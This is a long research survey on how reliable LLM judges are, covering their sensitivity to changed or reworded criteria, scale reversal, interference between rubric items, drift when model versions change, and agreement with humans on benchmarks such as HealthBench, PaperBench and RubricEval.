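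Even if a judge's verdicts nearly always change in the right direction, its threshold may not have moved by the right amount. The records come from ASSEBench, in which people labelled every record under both a strict and a lenient standard. Their two labels differ for only about 10% of the full collection. On records where the two labels agree, the four smaller judges still changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts. If the policies match the standards that people used, at least one of the judge's two verdicts is wrong wherever it changed its verdict on these records. But the policies may be further apart than the human standards were, so some of the changes could be justified.

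### Rewording the same policy

Weng and colleagues reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold. Versions that failed were rewritten again.

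Correcting for repeat noise greatly reduces the measured effect of rewording on GPT-5.4-mini. The model changed about 7.9% of its verdicts after rewording, but it also changed 6.8% when it received an identical prompt, so only about 1.1 percentage points are due to the rewording. Gemini-3-Flash hardly varied between identical runs, so nearly all of its changes are due to the wording.

In one record, an agent reposted copyrighted public-health information. People had labelled this behaviour safe under both standards, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also called it safe in three runs with the original policy and after a change of sentence structure. After the synonyms were introduced, the model called the same behaviour unsafe and cited the copyright notice.

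Weng and colleagues' figures show judges reacting more strongly to real changes of policy than to mere rewording, although the paper describes the two reactions as comparable. Gemini-3-Flash, the judge most sensitive to wording, changed 7.6% of its verdicts because of rewording and 35% because of the more lenient policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures are zero and 59%. The paper also reports that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict changes came from rewordings of clear cases, and counts these as unreasonable. They are probably random variation between runs, since this judge changed no more verdicts after rewording than it did between identical runs.

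Even a few per cent can matter when an evaluation compares two similar agents. A judge's weakness may also not show up in a test with another policy. When the experiment was repeated with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most sensitive, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 0.5%. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review dates changed 2.5% to 10.5% of these judges' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. That range is not corrected for repeat noise.

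Another test renumbers the rating scale but keeps the criterion the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reversed the labels, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that follows the labels should give the same score after conversion. On SummEval, GPT-5.4's converted score matched its original score 81.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% when it was given the original prompt again, so the reversal lowered agreement by about four percentage points. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's agreement by 25 points, from 90.1% to 65.2%.

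Gemma-4-31B shows why the repeat run is necessary. Its converted scores matched 80.8% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5.4's, but it reproduced 97.7% of its scores when nothing changed, so reversing the scale lowered its agreement by about 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's drop was larger on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. There, 58.9% of its converted scores matched, compared with 74.4% in the repeat run. These results suggest that GPT-5.4 mostly follows the stated meaning of the numbers. They don't show whether it would adapt to a reversed criterion, because the description of good work never changed.

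### Sensitivity and invariance together

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* combines the two properties in a profile. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let T be an edit. Then

S = the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), when T is irrelevant to the criterion

R = the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), when T changes the correct verdict

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both are useless, yet averaging S and R would give each judge 0.5. An R of 0.32 also means little by itself. A judge that changes 32% of its verdicts at random has the same R as one that reacts to 32% of meaningful edits and to no other edits, but the random judge has an S of 0.68 and the other has an S of 1.

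In the experiment, seven judge models assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some meaningful edits made a claim cover more, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others stated it more strongly, for example by removing "may" or adding "substantially". The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. Different models wrote, checked and judged the edits, but three people decided whether each edit made the claim go too far. Their decisions left 246 meaningful edits and 96 irrelevant ones.

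The annotators also exposed a problem with the irrelevant edits. The researchers had planned to include longer versions of the same claim, but the model writing them added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The annotators also could not agree on whether extra detail changes a claim, so the study excluded both kinds of lengthening.

Each judge gave a grade instead of a yes-or-no answer, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher. At these cut-offs, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. The high S is partly a result of the design, so it is more informative to compare the 31.9% of verdicts that changed after meaningful edits with the 5.5% that changed after irrelevant ones. The judges responded to the meaning of a claim but missed about two-thirds of the changes to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive (R = 0.561) and Llama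 4 Scout the least (R = 0.093).

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Covers more | 44.5% |
| Extension to another field or setting | Covers more | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Covers more | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Covers more | 29.9% |
| Removal of the conditions of the finding | Asserts more strongly | 37.9% |
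| Addition of an intensifier | Asserts more strongly | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge, such as "may" | Asserts more strongly | 21.0% |

On average, the judges detected 38.3% of edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of those that asserted it more strongly. All seven judges detected more of the broadening edits, although for one of them the difference was only 0.003. Edit size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both kinds of edit changed sentence length by a median of about 5%.

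The division between edits that widen a claim and edits that assert it more strongly is less clean than the averages suggest. Removing a finding's conditions counts as asserting it more strongly, but the judges noticed this more often than two of the widening edits, and a finding without its conditions arguably covers more situations too. The researchers later tried separating edits that change an explicit marker of scope from those that change a word of degree or certainty, which fits the results somewhat better. The safest conclusion is that these judges often miss a deleted "may" or an added "substantially". That is a serious weakness when evaluating a patient leaflet, where "helps" is a stronger claim than "may help".

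R could also understate how much the judges respond to edits, because a judge may lower its grade without crossing the cut-off that would change the verdict. All seven judges are also small or inexpensive models.

### Why the results differ

Bagaria and colleagues' percentages have different ideal values from those of Weng and colleagues, so they can't be compared directly, even though Bagaria and colleagues' look much worse. If the reversed criteria are exact negations, the ideal rate of change is 100%. When a policy becomes more lenient, the ideal rate depends on how many cases lie between the old and new thresholds, and it was about 10% according to ASSEBench's human labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts on safety and Qwen2.5-7B changed 32.2% of its verdicts on Llama's medical answers, but the first figure may be too high and the second is almost certainly too low.

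Model strength probably explains part of the conflict. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) compared panels of five smaller judges with panels of five frontier judges on the same expert-based criteria. The two panels' majority verdicts matched on an average of 83.7% of decisions, but the smaller judges split three to two on 30.7% of decisions, compared with 8.9% for the frontier judges. Such close verdicts are unlikely to reverse consistently when the criterion is reversed.

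*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing several judges' scores on individual criteria with those of a reference judge. The median rank correlation rose with the judges' capability, from 0.16 to 0.45 on a mathematics task and from 0.18 to 0.59 on a second task. Mistral-7B, which wrote Bagaria and colleagues' reversed criteria and responses, was the weakest judge in that comparison. Both studies compare models only with other models, so they show that stronger judges are more consistent but don't establish whether they are more often right.

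Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity doesn't explain their findings, but they used only one judge, so their experiments can't establish this. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the claim could be partly right, because GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage than GPT-3.5, but the damage also affected more of its scores for unrelated qualities.

A judge's sensitivity also depends on the type of criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the fewest verdicts of the five judges when the safety policy became more lenient, but it was the most sensitive of the seven judges of scientific claims. One test therefore can't establish how sensitive a model is in general. A policy that names a default verdict gives the judge a simple instruction, while detecting a missing "may" requires it to compare one word with the evidence. Results also depend on how the test is built, because a badly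 reversed criterion can make a correct judge look wrong.

No published experiment appears to have tested the frontier models of late 2026 on reversed versions of ordinary quality criteria, such as fluency or completeness. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the safety policies is the closest. It is encouraging on both sensitivity and invariance, but it covers only one model and one kind of policy. To settle the question, researchers would need to judge the same texts on the original criteria and on their exact negations, with reworded criteria and repeat runs as controls. They should include both a frontier judge and a 7-billion-parameter one.

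Researchers can also avoid artificial reversals by finding pairs of texts for which people's preference depends on the criterion. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2025) did this for answers to questions about images. Nine doctoral students compared the answers on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or conciseness. In 315 of the 425 pairs, one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on another. A judge that picks the better answer overall can't get all the criteria right on these pairs.

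The best of 25 judges got every criterion right on 32.8% of open-ended questions and 53.2% of reasoning questions. Guessing would achieve roughly 10%, given an average of about 3.3 criteria per pair. If errors on different criteria are independent, these results imply about 72% and 83% accuracy on a single criterion. These judges evidently used the criteria but were far from reliable in applying them.

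The pairs were also unusually difficult, because Xiong and colleagues had removed those on which three strong models agreed about overall quality. The strongest judges, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025, so newer models may well do better. Judges that other teams had trained on overall preferences were better at checking answers against the image, but not much better at following separate criteria.

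## Experiments that change the wording, the grouping or the model version

Researchers can test a judge's invariance by changing something irrelevant and counting how many verdicts change. They don't need to know which verdicts are correct. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would therefore pass, so a good result shows only that the judge is consistent.

### Rewording the instruction

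*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions meant to be equivalent. In one pair, the first instruction asks whether a statement is factually correct and the second asks whether it is accurate. The judges also received identical instructions again, to measure how often their verdicts change without any rewording. The effect of rewording is the share of verdicts that match when the instruction is repeated, minus the share that match when it is reworded.

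| Task | Possible answers | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Truth of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they accounted for similarities between models from the same company, the loss was clearly above 2 points only for the first two tasks. The loss for coherence is so high largely because the scale has five levels. When the team merged these into two, the loss fell to 7.4 points.

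A noisy judge can look stable on this measure. Suppose a judge passes a text with a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another. Two runs agree 52% of the time with the same wording and 48% of the time with different wordings. Agreement falls by only 4 percentage points, although the chance of passing changed by 20. On coherence, Llama 3 8B matched its own ratings every time when nothing changed but only 66.8% of the time after rewording. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell less, from 67.0% to 61.6%, but it started much lower. The averages in the table therefore leave out any judge that, with nothing changed, matched its own verdicts less than 90% of the time on that task.

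*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. The study ran five models with five versions of each prompt on 12 datasets. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Across wordings, the results by task and model average 0.40, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks, because the paper describes the human figures as normalised to a range of 0 to 1. If they were rescaled from a range of −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60.

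Some of the rewordings may also have changed the standard. One prompt asks whether a chat reply is understandable, and a reworded version asks whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. A reply full of jargon could pass the first and fail the second. Annotators who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a restructured rubric as a new instrument that needs its own test.

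Even so, rewording the prompt can change which system appears to be best. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on the correctness of their answers to reading questions, 43.3% of the models' positions differed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On one set of everyday dialogues, no positions changed, perhaps because the four models were further apart there than on the reading questions. Correlation with human ratings would not have revealed the problem, because the usual prompt's correlation was within 0.02 of the best wording's on all three datasets with public human ratings.

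### Order, numbering and repeated runs

A judge that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first. In a version of JudgeSense that Bellibatlu and colleagues later withdrew, the correct candidate always came first. Most judges looked perfectly stable, but a judge could get that result by always answering "A". The current version presents every pair in both orders, and the typical judge chose the first candidate about half the time. That rules out a strong general preference for the first position but not smaller effects on individual pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier work on 12 judges that found position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality.

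A judge's verdicts also should not depend on which number means "excellent". In the scale-reversal experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Reversing the numbers lowered agreement by more than 2 points beyond the variation between repeated runs in 30 of the 35 combinations. Scoring each text in both directions and averaging the scores raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but it required twice as many calls. The largest gain in Kendall correlation was 0.040, and most were under 0.02.

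Verdicts also vary between repeated runs because of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. With identical prompts, Subasic and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 near zero temperature and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Random sampling can thus change verdicts about as much as rewording does. Even at temperature zero, one DeepSeek judge in JudgeSense repeated its own coherence rating only 63% of the time.

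### Judging several criteria in one call

Judging all of a rubric's items in one call is cheaper than judging them separately, but the verdict on one item can change because of the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference.

The study had four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters judge items both separately and together. On medical answers from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of items. But an answer can have up to ten items, and the verdicts on all of them matched for only 36% of answers. Random variation explains little of this, since every model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time across repeated runs.

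Changing only the order of the items also changed verdicts, as did adding items from unrelated conversations. The effect grew with the number of items. On research questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores for items judged together differed from its scores for the same items judged separately by an average of 0.20 points with two items and 0.36 with eight.

In one example, Qwen3-14B judged a model's answer to a fill-in-the-blank question, "business ethics management". It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged each criterion separately. When it judged them together with readability, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support. Measurements of Qwen3-14B's attention show that its later analyses draw on earlier ones.

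The study's remedy, SARA, trains the model to analyse each item in a joint call as it would in a separate call. On the research questions, the share of answers on which all of Qwen3-14B's verdicts matched rose from 23% to 52%. Training requires access to the model's weights, so users of a hosted model have to pay for separate calls instead.

Judging items separately is not necessarily better than judging them jointly. The study used GPT-4.1 as an outside judge on HealthBench, and Qwen3-8B agreed with it on 77.3% of items when judging them jointly and 72.9% when judging them separately. SARA lowered the joint figure to 73.1%. Seeing other items may sometimes give a small model useful context. The two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when judging items separately.

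### An audit of essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested 12 LLM judges with methods for checking human examiners. Its author fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores. The judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and most also scored 1,400 English essays. They scored each essay at least three times.

The judges differed most in severity (how strictly they scored). On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge's average was 30 points above the human average, and the strictest judge's was 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant difference in severity doesn't affect correlation. The records don't identify the people who scored these essays, so the human average may not be a sound standard, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on it.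 On the English essays, each scored by two trained people, the standard deviation of the judges' severity was 8 to 15 times that implied by the human pair.

Repeating the scoring made the results more stable but not more accurate. Nine judges met the study's consistency threshold with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English tasks, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between the two human raters.

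Severity matters most when a score is used to make a decision. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays despite passing scores from human markers. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing scores from human markers.

The audit also measured halo, in which a rater's scores on different traits move together more than the essays warrant. A statistical model estimates each essay's quality, each rater's severity and each trait's difficulty, then uses these to predict the scores. If the differences between a rater's actual and predicted scores are still correlated across traits, a general impression of each essay has probably influenced all its trait scores.

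The planned analysis compared judges' scores for the Brazilian essays with human scores for two sets of English essays. The average correlation between residuals was 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the humans, barely enough to meet the study's criterion for greater halo. But the languages, essays and traits all differed, so the author had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one statistical model to all the scores. In this comparison, the human raters showed greater halo than the judges.

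| English essays | Judges (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Much of the reversal comes from the human figures, which were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people, although the human scores had not changed. A likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from whatever scores it receives. With only two people in the model, it counts an impression they share as quality and subtracts it. With 11 judges added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges, so an impression that only the people share remains as halo. The second comparison is fairer about the essays and traits, but this effect may favour the judges. The study leaves the question unresolved.

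When six inexpensive judges scored each trait in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which suggests that part of the halo comes from interference between criteria.

### Replacing the model with a newer version

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Brazilian essays. Agreement in the table is the quadratic weighted kappa between the judges' scores and the human scores.

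| Change of version | Shift in average score | Agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38, 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Newer versions were not consistently stricter, so a team can't correct for an upgrade without measuring its effect. The author had predicted that severity would shift but agreement would not, yet agreement changed in four of the five pairs. Agreement rose when the new version's average score was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. Correlations with human scores changed by 0.03 at most, so the changes in agreement seem to come mainly from the shifts in severity. All the judges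 ran on Amazon's cloud service, and changes to its software could have contributed. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the author partway through the study, so it never scored the English essays.

A new version can also stop distinguishing between texts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that selects the top 30% of proposals. The new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed. Choosing at random would have changed about 70%.

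When a product's average score falls after an update, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) creates test cases for this problem by changing the judge but not the texts, for instance by instructing the judge to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. A simple safeguard is to have the old and new judges score the same texts. In the essay audit, 20 essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts, while the fifth, a 19-point shift, needed about 100. Adjusting each version of the judge with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average.

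*ROSE* (2026), an evaluation method for database queries, labels each score with the judge model and its release month. It adopts a new judge only if that judge agrees better with experts on a test set, and keeps old scores under their original label.

### What a fixed metric's stability is worth

BLEU gives the same score every year if the text, references and settings stay the same. COMET does too, apart from tiny numerical differences, as long as the team keeps the same weights and software. This is an advantage over a hosted judge when tracking a system for several years, because the hosted judge may change or disappear.

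But a repeatable score isn't necessarily valid. Unigram F1, for example, will always give a high score to the river sentence in which the bridges opened instead of closing. Fixed metrics don't take a rubric as input, so they automatically pass tests that reword it, but they also can't respond when the criterion changes. A fairer test would reword the reference or the text being scored, which can greatly change an overlap score.

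Fixed-metric scores also change with the software's settings. In the first river example, candidate B's unigram F1 was 0.11 when only words counted. If the software also counts commas and full stops as tokens, B shares two tokens with the reference instead of one, and its score rises to 0.19.

Fixed-rubric metrics are more stable because they are frozen, but a team can also freeze a language model by downloading its weights. In JudgeSense, Llama 3 8B was as repeatable as a formula when the coherence prompt stayed the same, but it was still among the judges most affected by rewording. Freezing a judge therefore protects its scores from new model versions, but rewording the prompt can still change them.

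### Averaging over wordings and locking the rubric

One way to reduce sensitivity to wording is to combine results from several prompts. On the three datasets that Subasic and colleagues could check, the usual prompt's correlation with human ratings was between 0.42 and 0.49, and averaging five prompts raised it to 0.54 or 0.55. Using only verdicts shared by more than half of the prompts raised it to between 0.55 and 0.63, but this excludes texts without a majority verdict. Five prompts require five times as many calls as one, though a small classifier that predicts which texts need all five reduced the average to about two calls per text. The study did not compare five different prompts with one prompt run five times, so repetition may account for part of the gain.

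RULERS, the system Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, fixes one interpretation of the rubric. A language model turns the rubric into a 20-item checklist and rules for evidence. The software saves these with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and uses them for every text.

The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and quotes supporting sentences where the criterion allows it. A program checks that the quotes occur in the text. The marks for each trait are then added and rescaled. For example, marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on five items total 6 out of 10, which becomes 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the trait scores into overall scores with the same spread as the human scores.

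The table shows agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The middle column shows the results of asking directly for a score and adding the same calibration.

| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
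| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

Calibration explains part of the improvement, but less than half of it on both kinds of essay. For summaries, the difference between the last two columns is about the size of the sampling error, and with only 100 human-scored examples the calibrated direct score was ahead. RULERS used an average of 4,812 tokens per essay, compared with 1,421 for a direct request.

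Locking the rubric seems to have contributed only a little to agreement. When the judge reread the original rubric for every text, kappa on the English essays fell from 0.708 to 0.677, a drop within the margin of error. Hong and colleagues also report that paraphrasing or reordering the rubric had little effect on agreement with people, though individual scores may still have changed.

The saved checklist is also only one of several that the model could have written. When Hong and colleagues had the checklist for the summary rubric generated three times, each version had 20 items, but the number requiring a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking the checklist prevents later changes but doesn't show that it is the right one. Similarly, checking that a quote appears in the text doesn't show that it justifies the mark.

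RULERS keeps much of the flexibility of instructions until the rubric is locked. A hospital could write any criteria it wanted for its discharge leaflets. If it later needed a version for children, it could change an ordinary judge's prompt in minutes, but with RULERS it would need a new checklist and a new set of human-scored leaflets for calibration. It would probably also need to recalibrate after changing the judge model, because model versions differ in how severely they score. Even so, this is easier than collecting enough ratings to train a metric such as COMET.

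The effort is reasonable when the same rubric will apply to thousands of texts. It makes little sense for an instance-specific rubric, because a single prompt rarely has 100 or 200 human-scored answers. A team could still lock such a rubric's wording, judge its items separately and require quotes, but it would have to skip the calibration to human scores.

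## Item-by-item checks against expert-written rubrics

Without human-scored answers for calibration, the reliability of an instance-specific rubric depends on how well it is written and how accurate each verdict is. In several large benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, experts write pass-or-fail criteria for each prompt, a language model replaces human graders in deciding whether the text meets each one, and a formula adds up the verdicts.

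### HealthBench and PaperBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, pairs 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

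*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Where a physician's rubric anticipated a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. An overall quality rating would not have distinguished omissions from dangerous advice.

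OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts using macro-F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that this measure is less affected than raw agreement when one verdict is much more common. If 80% of criteria are met, a grader that passes everything agrees with physicians 80% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's test and 0.707 when Agnoli and colleagues repeated it on 3,000 answers. Physicians scored 0.681 against each other. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as reliable as another physician on these criteria, about which physicians often disagreed.

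The physicians' verdicts covered only 34 consensus criteria that many conversations share. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 85% of the criteria were written for a single conversation. The agreement figure therefore doesn't directly measure agreement on the kind of criterion that makes up most of the benchmark. Conversation-specific criteria may be easier to judge if they name a concrete fact, or harder if they require more medical knowledge.

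*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. The researchers wrote each paper's rubric with one of its original authors. Each rubric is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail items, each for checking whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's.

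Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If an item has half the weight of its branch and the branch has a fifth of the weight of the whole tree, the item accounts for 10% of the final score. An item deep in a branch with many items may account for less than 0.1%, so the effect of a judge's error depends greatly on which item it affects.

The judge receives the paper, the rubric, one item to grade and the ten most relevant files. Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. The judge they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. Grading one submission cost about $66, while a human expert needed tens of hours. They acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert.

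### LLMBar and its filter

Researchers tested LLM evaluators on choices between whole answers before testing their verdicts on single criteria. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They adapted 100 natural pairs from existing data and built the other 319 to mislead. For many of these, they found an instruction similar to the original and used a stronger model's polished answer to it as the wrong answer.

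They then showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT evaluators in both orders and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were correct. This filter probably explains why GPT-3.5 later scored only 36.4% on the adversarial pairs, since it kept pairs on which closely related judges had failed. That score shows that attractive wrong answers can mislead a judge, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

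When asked only which answer was better, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. General rules, such as putting obedience to the instruction first, raised the adversarial figure to 80.8%, and having GPT-4 also write criteria for each instruction raised it only to 82.0%. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of a sample. But choosing the better answer doesn't show that a judge can check a particular requirement, because the other answer may be worse in several ways.

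### RubricEval's easy and hard criteria

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on one requirement at a time. Each of its 3,486 cases has an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion that people wrote or verified, and the judge decides whether the response meets the criterion.

Language models produced most of the labels. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first checked each response against its full list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded any criterion all four agreed on. The four then checked the disputed criteria one at a time and gave reasons. The cases where they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the reasons and gave their own verdicts, and the cases where these two agreed became the hard set. The table gives balanced accuracy.

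| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

Some of these results follow from how Pan and colleagues built the test. The four models disagreed on every hard case, so one to three of them were wrong each time. Their average accuracy on those verdicts therefore had to be between 25% and 75%, regardless of their ability. The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly result from this selection, and o3 has an advantage because it helped set the labels. People agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160 cases, so the small gap between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro means little. Even the easy cases are harder than an average checklist item, because the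 test leaves out items that the models settled immediately.

Pan and colleagues also compared checking all the criteria at once with checking each one separately, with and without giving reasons before the verdict. They used a sample of easy and hard cases.

| Judge | List, no reasons | List, with reasons | Separate, no reasons | Separate, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |
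| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |

Judges scored 7 to 9 points higher in every comparison when they gave reasons. Part of GPT-4.1's gain is circular, because the labels for the easy cases came from judges, including GPT-4.1, that checked criteria separately and gave reasons. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on those cases when it worked the same way. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling and gained about as much, which suggests the benefit is real. On the hard cases, checking criteria separately instead of as a list added only 4 to 5 points when the judges gave reasons.

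Most of the four judges in the error analysis did poorly at judging whether a response stayed on topic, had the right format, met a general standard of quality, completed the task or kept to a persona. Vague criteria are hard for people too, but some of the other mistakes were avoidable. GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time about whether items were in the required order, although a short program could often check this.

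The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark's results. When three judges assessed the same model's responses against all the rubric items at once, without giving reasons, the model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges checked each item separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

### Long reports, code and spreadsheets

People labelled every case in RuVerBench, which makes its results easier to interpret. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 1,615 checks on research reports and 843 on records of coding agents at work. The coding records average 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the reports. Two groups labelled each check independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues resolved the rest by going back to the evidence. The table gives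 balanced accuracy, averaged over four types of criterion.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best model for each kind of text comes close to the human labellers, even though the comparison favours the humans because the final labels were derived from their own. Agreement on individual criteria is much better evidence for replacing raters than a correlation with overall quality, since the judge has to decide correctly whether a text meets a specific requirement. But Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date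 given, so more errors are likely with an unfiltered rubric.

In many errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, an agent rightly refused to print a secret key but told the user about the confidential rule behind the refusal. The criterion was that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions, but the judge wrongly passed it because it had refused to share the key.

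The three strongest judges mostly made different mistakes, which overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on code. A vote among different models might therefore correct more errors than repeated votes by one model. When Peng and colleagues tested repeated votes, nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes.

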